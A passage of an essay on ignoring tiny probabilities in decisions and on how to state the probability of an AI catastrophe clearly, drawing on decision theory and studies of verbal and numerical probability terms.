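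Nicholas Smith, another philosopher, holds that people may ignore tiny probabilities but don't have to. Nobody can calculate with perfect precision, so he thinks a rule for decisions must tolerate small errors, including treating a probability just above zero as zero. Wilkinson objects that if people may ignore any probability below some small threshold, the same tolerance lets them ignore any below twice that threshold, then three times, and eventually every probability. Smith's preferred version sets the threshold below the least probable outcome whenever the number of outcomes is finite, so it would not let anyone ignore a one in a million risk of extinction.

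Any fixed threshold also leaves some of the original problem in place. Under Monton's threshold, a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of a large enough prize still beats any certain good, while a slightly smaller chance is worth nothing. Kosonen points out that the two gambles seem equally objectionable. Making the threshold vague makes the change less abrupt but doesn't remove the fanatical choices above it.

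### Dividing one risk into 25

Whether a risk falls below a threshold can depend on how finely someone describes the possible outcomes. Suppose the chance of human extinction from AI is 0.1%, and we ignore probabilities below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. The risk is ten times the threshold, so it counts, and the expected number of deaths is eight million.

Suppose an analyst lists 25 ways AI might cause extinction, such as an engineered virus or a war that AI systems start. Each has a probability of 1 in 25,000, and no two can happen together. Every item on the list is below the threshold, so the analyst ignores them all and reports zero expected deaths, even though the probability that one of them happens is 1 in 1,000.

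The same thing happens when a risk is divided over time. A 10% risk of extinction over a century, spread evenly, is about 1 in 350,000 a day. That is below both Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, so someone who applied either one each day would never act on the risk.

One repair Kosonen mentions is to count outcomes of equal value as a single outcome. All 25 routes end in extinction, so the analyst would have to add up their probabilities. But if some routes involve slightly more suffering than others, their values differ and they count as separate outcomes again.

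Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better repair, tail discounting, which ranks outcomes from worst to best and largely ignores only the extremes at each end. Suppose the 25 routes in the example differ slightly in how bad they are. The two worst have a combined probability of 0.008%, which is below the threshold, but the three worst have 0.012%, which is above it. Tail discounting therefore drops only the two worst and lowers the danger's probability from 0.1% to roughly 0.09%. The analyst can no longer make the danger disappear by describing it in more detail. However, Beckstead and Thomas don't endorse the method, because it is still timid.

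Thresholds can also fail when many people each face a tiny risk. In one of Kosonen's examples, someone fires a gun into the air above a crowd. If each of 40,000 people has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being hit, Buffon's threshold lets every one of them ignore the danger, even though the chance that the bullet hits someone is 80%.

### Paying to avoid your own future choice

People who ignore small probabilities can also lose money for certain. The following example adapts a pair of lottery tickets from Kosonen's thesis, again with a threshold of 1 in 10,000.

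1. Anna holds a ticket that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1,000. This is above the threshold, so she values the ticket at $1.
2. She knows that if she wins, the organizer will offer to replace the $1,000 with a 1 in 100 chance of $1 million. At that point she would accept, because the chance is above the threshold and worth $10,000.
3. Before the draw, her chance of getting the $1 million this way is 1 in 100,000. This is below the threshold, so she values the whole plan at zero.
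4. She therefore pays the organizer 50 cents not to make the offer.

Anna ends up with the ticket she already had and 50 cents less. She could have kept both by refusing the later swap. She loses the money because she gives the same prize no weight before the draw and a great deal after it. Philosophers call an arrangement that exploits someone in this way a money pump.

Chances right at the threshold cause another problem. If Anna ignores only chances below 1 in 10,000, and she has exactly a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning $10 million, her ticket is worth $1,000 to her. If there is also a 0.1% risk that the organizer will cancel the ticket, her chance of winning falls just below the threshold and she values the ticket at nothing. She would therefore pay almost $1,000 to remove a risk that lowers the ticket's expected value by $1.

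Anna could try to commit herself in advance to refusing the swap. Kosonen considers this and several other escapes and finds none plausible. *Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen 2024), the published version of the argument, concludes that money pumps like the first one undermine the case for discounting small probabilities. They show that such a policy is inconsistent, but not that it would do much harm in ordinary life, where few people meet an organizer who knows their threshold.

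### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, attributes the mistake to the estimates rather than to the rule for using them. He thinks people should treat a surprising estimate as one piece of evidence and combine it with their prior, which is what they would have expected beforehand. The weaker the support for the estimate, the closer the result should stay to the prior.

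Suppose that, in your experience, projects costing $1 million save 200 lives on average, with a standard deviation of 100. Someone proposes a new project and claims a much higher figure. If both the prior and the errors in the claim follow the usual bell curve, the adjusted estimate is

prior + weight × (claim − prior),

where the weight is 100² / (100² + error²), and "error" is the standard deviation of the claim's errors.

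| Claimed lives saved | Error | Weight on the claim | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 50% | 5,100 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 297 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 201 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.000001% | 200.01 |

The last two rows show why this helps against Pascal's mugger. If the possible error grows along with the promise, a bigger promise makes less difference, so the mugger gains nothing by inflating it. Nobody has to choose a threshold below which probabilities are ignored.

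The main reply is that the adjustment depends too much on the prior. With this bell curve, the probability that a project saves more than 1,200 lives per million dollars is less than one in 10²³. Yet the campaign that eradicated smallpox cost around $300 million and has prevented tens of millions of deaths, which is far above that rate. A prior under which such successes are practically impossible is itself an extreme claim and needs evidence. If the prior allows for a few enormous successes, the adjustment shrinks large estimates much less.

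Karnofsky answers that his prior concerns how good a proposal is compared with the alternatives, and doesn't assign a tiny probability to any particular event. A person can overrate a proposal by overestimating its chance of success, but also by overlooking the long-term benefits of helping people now. He adds that evidence can quickly overcome a very low prior. If someone picks a random whole number between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰ and tells you what it is, that one report raises the probability that they picked that number from almost zero to more than half.

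He also agrees that the adjustment does not rule out giving money to reduce existential risk. It counts against a charity that relies on the size of the stakes without giving strong reasons to think it will succeed. This seems to be the most useful part of his proposal, and it holds whichever curve describes the prior. People must still argue about how strong the reasons are, but the disagreement over AI is mostly about that already.

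### Four probabilities compared

The table applies these views to four possible values of the risk of an AI catastrophe this century, treated as a single risk. The last column extends Karnofsky's idea from projects to the risk itself. It assumes a prior of 0.1% and moves each estimate halfway towards that prior on a logarithmic scale. Both the prior and the halfway rule are illustrative.

| Risk | Lewis | Price | Expected value without a limit | Buffon | Monton | Halfway to a prior of 0.1% |
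|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Not Pascalian | Take seriously | Counts | Counts | Counts | 1% |
| 1% | Not Pascalian | Take seriously | Counts | Counts | Counts | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | Not Pascalian | Take seriously | Counts | Counts | Counts | 0.1% |
| One in a million | Not Pascalian, but only just | Take seriously | Counts | Ignored | Counts | 0.003% |

None of these views allows anyone to ignore a 0.1% risk, so most people who estimate the danger from AI don't need to solve the puzzles about fanaticism. One in a million would count as zero only under Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds. Those thresholds matter more for one person's chance of making a difference. The figure of 50 in a million for a career in AI safety is below Buffon's threshold but above Condorcet's.

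Shrinking can also raise an estimate. If someone claims, on weak evidence, that the risk is only one in a million, the adjusted estimate is 0.003%, about 30 times higher.

A risk may be too large to ignore but still too small to justify a particular response. A one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe would justify a modest safety program. The choice of theory matters most for a response like a worldwide ban on a useful technology, which that risk would justify only if people also count vast numbers of future lives and set no limit on expected value.

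### When the probability is unknown and caution is costly

Someone who has no idea whether the risk is 10%, 1%, 0.1% or one in a million can still calculate an expected value. The result depends almost entirely on how much weight the 10% figure should get. If all four figures seem equally likely, the average is about 2.8%, slightly above the 2% break-even point for the precaution that halves the risk and does as much harm as 80 million deaths. If a one-in-a-million risk seems 90% likely and a 10% risk seems 10% likely, the average is about 1% and the precaution is no longer worthwhile.

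A threshold doesn't help much here, because even a 1% chance that the 10% figure is right puts the average probability at ten times Buffon's threshold.

Some decision theorists think it is misleading to average probabilities that nobody knows. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed judging each option by its expected value under the worst probabilities one can't rule out. Suppose the risk could be anything up to 10%. Doing nothing then has a worst case of 800 million expected deaths. The precaution halves that to 400 million and adds its own 80 million, so it is better, with a total of 480 million. But the same caution has to apply to the side effects of restricting AI. If those could cause up to 500 million deaths, the precaution's worst case is 900 million, and doing nothing is better.

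Fanatics have more trouble with side effects. A restriction on AI might slightly lower the risk of extinction but also slightly raise it, for example by delaying a technology that could stop a pandemic. These two effects are unlikely to cancel exactly, as with the mugger's threat and its opposite. With 10⁴⁰ future lives at stake, the remaining difference would outweigh 80 million deaths today.

Price says that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, but that people still have to use them when doing nothing is one of the options. He would put the burden of proof on those who want to dismiss the danger. That is reasonable when a precaution has little downside, but when it could itself kill millions, its supporters need to share the burden. Karnofsky's adjustment supports the same conclusion, provided people apply it to speculative estimates of a precaution's downsides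 as well as its benefits.

It can also be worth finding out more before choosing. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 10% or one in a million, and the same precaution would itself lose 80 million lives. Taking it immediately would save 200 million lives in expectation, or 120 million after subtracting those lost. If research first showed which figure was right, people would take the precaution only if the risk was 10%. Before the research, there is a 50% chance that they will take it, saving 400 million lives and losing 80 million, so the expected net gain is 160 million. The research would therefore save 40 million more lives in expectation than acting immediately, as long as the answer arrived before the catastrophe.

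## Stating a probability so that it is understood

People need a probability to weigh a precaution against a risk, and "nonzero" doesn't give them one. A speaker can instead give a single number, a range, a bound such as "at least 1%", a word with its number beside it, or a comparison with a familiar risk. A speaker who has no estimate can say so. Psychologists have tested several of these forms in intelligence forecasts, climate projections and medicine leaflets, but apparently not in statements about AI catastrophe.

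### Directive 203's scale

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, tells analysts what their words for likelihood mean. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, offers two sets of terms:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
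| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale has no term for probabilities below 1%, such as the superforecasters' 0.38%. Analysts who put the risk of extinction at 6%, 10% or 19% would all have to call it "very unlikely", although 19% implies more than three times as many expected deaths as 6%.

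Other organizations define the same words differently. According to Teigen's *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022), "likely" means 60–90% at NATO, 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and 66–100% at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). A 58% chance is therefore "likely" only under the US intelligence definition, and a 95% chance only under the IPCC's.

ODNI also wants analysts to make clear what outcome they mean and when it might happen. They may not put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because readers can misread the combination. For example, a reader could easily take "I have low confidence that a catastrophe is unlikely" to mean that a catastrophe is likely.

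### Whether readers look up the scale

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested whether members of the public understand these words as the directive defines them. Their 924 participants, about half from Australia, read eight statements from US intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. For each statement, they gave a lowest, highest and best estimate of the probability its writers meant.

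Participants saw the statements in one of four formats, chosen at random. The first group saw only the words. The second could click a link to the whole scale, and the third could move the mouse over a word to see its range. The fourth saw the range in brackets after the word, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

The researchers then measured how much each participant's range overlapped with the official one. For example, the official range for "very unlikely" was 5–20%. If a participant answered 1–15%, the two ranges share 10 percentage points (5–15%) and together cover 19 (1–20%), so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%.

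| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the scale | 39% | 64% |
| Range on mouse-over | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Only the brackets helped much. Of the people who had a link, 47% clicked it at least once, and those who did looked at the scale for about two of the eight statements. Wintle and colleagues describe an earlier study of IPCC statements in which participants clicked the link only one time in eight. Häggström's footnote about "nonzero" probably has the same problem, because readers have to leave the sentence to find out what the word means.

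As expected, people did best with the answer in front of them. More surprisingly, 18% of their best estimates still fell outside the range they had just read.

Professionals don't reliably follow the official scales either. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, tested 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets. Participants saw a chart with lines linking people to an insurgent group, and judged how likely each person was to belong to it. The likelihood was shown by a word on the line, or by the line's darkness or thickness. Interpretations varied widely in all three formats, so replacing words with these graphics would not solve the problem.

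### Words, numbers or both

In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) investigated whether a word such as "likely" is needed at all. They showed 1,202 people in the United States and Canada an invented forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. An analyst considered it "likely" or "unlikely" that half of them would die or, in another version, that half would survive. Participants had first seen NATO's scale, which defines "likely" as 60–90% and "unlikely" as 10–40%. Some then read the forecast with only the word, some with only the range, and some with both.

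Among participants who had seen the scale with its numbers, the average agreement between the range they gave and the intended range was 40% for those who read only the word, 72% for those who read the word and range together, and 75% for those who read the range alone. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance, so adding the word did not measurably help.

People who read only the words hardly distinguished "likely" from "unlikely", and their median estimate was at or close to 50% for both. In this group, 37% gave an answer within one percentage point of 50%, compared with 9% of those who read both word and range and 6% of those who read only the range. The forecast's mention of "half" of the civilians may have prompted some of these answers, but all three groups read it.

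In some medicine leaflets, adding a word such as "rare" to a number made the number harder to understand. Yang, Wang and colleagues review a study of 120 patients taking statins in *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (2026). Patients told that a side effect was "rare" put its chance at 18% on average, while those given the equivalent number put it at 2.1%. Both estimates were far too high, since "rare" in European leaflets means at most 1 in 1,000. In another trial, with 339 people, estimates for every side effect of a cancer drug were higher when a word accompanied the number, although only four of the differences were statistically significant.

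If "nonzero" makes people think of zero, "a nonzero chance (10%)" could come across as less than "a 10% chance". Nobody has tested this, but leaving the word out avoids the problem.

### What each form conveys

A single number is the easiest form to compare and use in a calculation, but other people can quote it without its caveats and hold it against the speaker later. It can also mislead if the speaker leaves out the period it covers, which is common. *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?* audited 198 leaflets and websites that help patients choose a treatment, and found that only 68 gave the period over which a risk applied.

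Ancker, Benda and colleagues, in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, conclude from a systematic review that writing a probability as "1 in X" affects how large it seems and how people feel about it. A writer comparing two risks should therefore use the same form for both, such as 10% and 0.01%, rather than 10% and "1 in 10,000". In medicine, "1 in 100" can refer to actual patients, but a "1 in 100" chance of human extinction only expresses how likely the speaker thinks it is.

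A range shows that the speaker is unsure, but readers may not know what it covers. "Between 1% and 30%" could mean that experts disagree, that the speaker finds every figure in the range defensible, or that an official scale defines a word that way. In the format that Wintle and colleagues tested, an analyst whose own range was 6–9% would still have to print 5–20% beside "very unlikely". *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, a re-analysis of their data, suggests dropping the words and printing only ranges, partly because analysts could then give their own.

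Readers also have to guess where in the range the speaker's best estimate lies. The middle of 1–30% is 15.5%, but someone who thinks in multiples might put it at 5.5%, because 5.5% is 5.5 times 1% and 30% is about 5.5 times 5.5%. A speaker who has a best guess can remove this ambiguity by adding, for example, "my best guess is 5%."

A bound such as "at least 1%" commits the speaker to less, and it may be enough for a decision, because a precaution worthwhile at 1% is also worthwhile at any higher probability. However, listeners may treat the bound as the estimate, or a reporter may reverse it, as when Hubinger's "more than 10%" became "under 10%". In climate research that Wintle and colleagues cite, people understood "unlikely" better with the range "0–33%" beside it than with "<33%". Speakers should give both ends of the range if they can, and otherwise might say "at least 1%, and possibly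 much more".

If an organization insists on using a word, it should give the number in the same sentence and choose a word that fits it. "A small probability (10%)" is better than "unlikely (10%)" for a danger people ought to prepare for. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) found that people took "unlikely" and "a small probability" to mean similar percentages, between 15% and 19% on average. But 91% of those who read that a flood was "unlikely" chose a reason why it would not happen, compared with 43% of those who read that there was "a small probability" of one. The paper also describes a computer game in which fewer people evacuated when told that a landslide was "unlikely".

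Comparisons help readers understand unfamiliar probabilities. The chance of guessing a four-digit PIN on the first try is 1 in 10,000, and the chance of guessing its last digit is 1 in 10. Comparisons with everyday dangers are more likely to mislead. If someone says that extinction is less probable than a car accident, listeners may conclude that they can accept the risk as they accept the risk of driving, although a car accident doesn't kill everyone. None of the 198 decision aids in the audit compared a risk with a familiar one.

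Someone who has no estimate is right to say so openly and decline to give a probability. But the audience then has no number to calculate from and may assume one themselves, as the introduction to Ibrahim's "It's not zero" did. To prevent this, the speaker can leave out "nonzero", say that they mean neither a large nor a small probability, and explain what they would need to know to give an estimate. ODNI similarly asks analysts to identify the causes of their uncertainty and the developments that would change it.

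### Objections to numbers

Stating a probability as a number can convey information that a common phrase would lose. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to the coarser categories that such phrases stand for. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, so the differences between the original numbers contained real information. This counts against the concern, which the paper notes among some scholars and officials, that numbers merely give subjective judgments an "illusion of rigor".

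That is strong evidence for forecasts about elections and wars, where forecasters soon learn the outcome. It doesn't show that anyone can tell a 6% risk of extinction from a 9% risk, or answer Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about whether such estimates mean anything. But an unsure speaker can still give a round number or a wide range and call it a personal judgment, which shows the uncertainty that "nonzero" hides.

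People also seem less bothered by the appearance of rigor once they are used to it. From 2004 to 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit printed numbers out of ten beside its words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". In an account summarized by Wintle and colleagues, the unit's head, Alan Barnes, says staff at first feared that numbers, especially percentages, would look scientifically calculated. He says the staff got used to the numbers and paid closer attention to the judgments behind them. Barnes was assessing his own project, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment.

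Speakers may also fear losing credibility if they say 10% and nothing happens. That wouldn't show they were wrong, because nine out of ten events with a 10% probability should not happen. But audiences don't always judge forecasters that way. In two experiments reported in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019), forecasters who gave a low probability in numbers kept more credibility than those who used words if the event happened, and less if it didn't. For high forecasts, the format made no difference.

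The objection is therefore partly right. If the century passes safely, someone who said "10%" may look worse than someone who said "unlikely". If the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to credit the person who said "10%". But this is a disadvantage for the speaker, and the audience still needs to know the size of the risk now. Mandel and Irwin mention several studies in which people preferred to give probabilities in words but to receive them in numbers. They also repeat an earlier suggestion that some people like words because words are harder to check.

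Finally, some listeners hear "10%" and conclude that the event won't happen. Some evidence of this comes from medicine. *Beyond Fracture Probability* (2026) reports that patients often regard a 20% or higher risk of breaking a bone as low or intermediate, although doctors consider it high. Rabi's pneumonia example was meant to correct the same mistake.

"Unlikely" is worse in this respect. In one of the experiments by Juanchich and colleagues, 802 people in the UK read a projection that global warming would reach 3 °C. A "10–33% probability" and "a small probability" mostly made readers think this might happen, while "unlikely" made them think it might not. Readers of the numbers also believed that more scientists agreed with the projection, but they were no more worried about it. A number can therefore convey that a danger is real without persuading anyone to act. A speaker who wants people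 to act also has to explain why 10% is too high.

### One claim for four speakers

Any of the four people below could say "The probability of AI catastrophe is nonzero." The rewritten versions have the same outcome, period and condition, and differ only in the probability.

| What the speaker believes | What the speaker could say |
|---|---|
| 10% | "I think there is about a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction, or permanently and drastically damage humanity's prospects, by 2100 if nobody does more to prevent it than they do now. This is my judgment, not a calculation." |
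| 0.01% | "I think there is about a 0.01% chance that AI will cause human extinction, or permanently and drastically damage humanity's prospects, by 2100 if nobody does more to prevent it than they do now. That is the chance of guessing a four-digit PIN on the first try." |
| 1–30% | "I think the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or permanently and drastically damage humanity's prospects, by 2100 is somewhere between 1% and 30% if nobody does more to prevent it than they do now. I could defend any figure in that range." |
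| No estimate | "I can't estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or permanently and drastically damage humanity's prospects, by 2100, even assuming that nobody does more to prevent it than they do now. I don't mean that it is small or large. I would first need to know whether people can control an AI much more capable than they are." |

These sentences are longer than the original, and a speaker in a hurry will want to shorten them. The speaker can shorten the definition of the outcome to "human extinction" if that is all they mean, although they may then have to lower the probability. Stating the condition matters most when the speaker is assuming a particular future, such as one in which companies build superintelligence.

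### A rule for reporters

A reporter who paraphrases an estimate should name the person who gave it and keep the number, any "about" or "more than" in front of it, the outcome and period it covers, and any condition attached to it. If the person gave no number, the reporter should say so. If the reporter divides a figure for a century by ten to get one for a decade, or turns "10%" into "unlikely", the result is the reporter's own claim.

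Axios could have replaced "a non-zero chance" with this: "Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, personally puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He is worried about future superintelligence and thinks the risk from current models is low."
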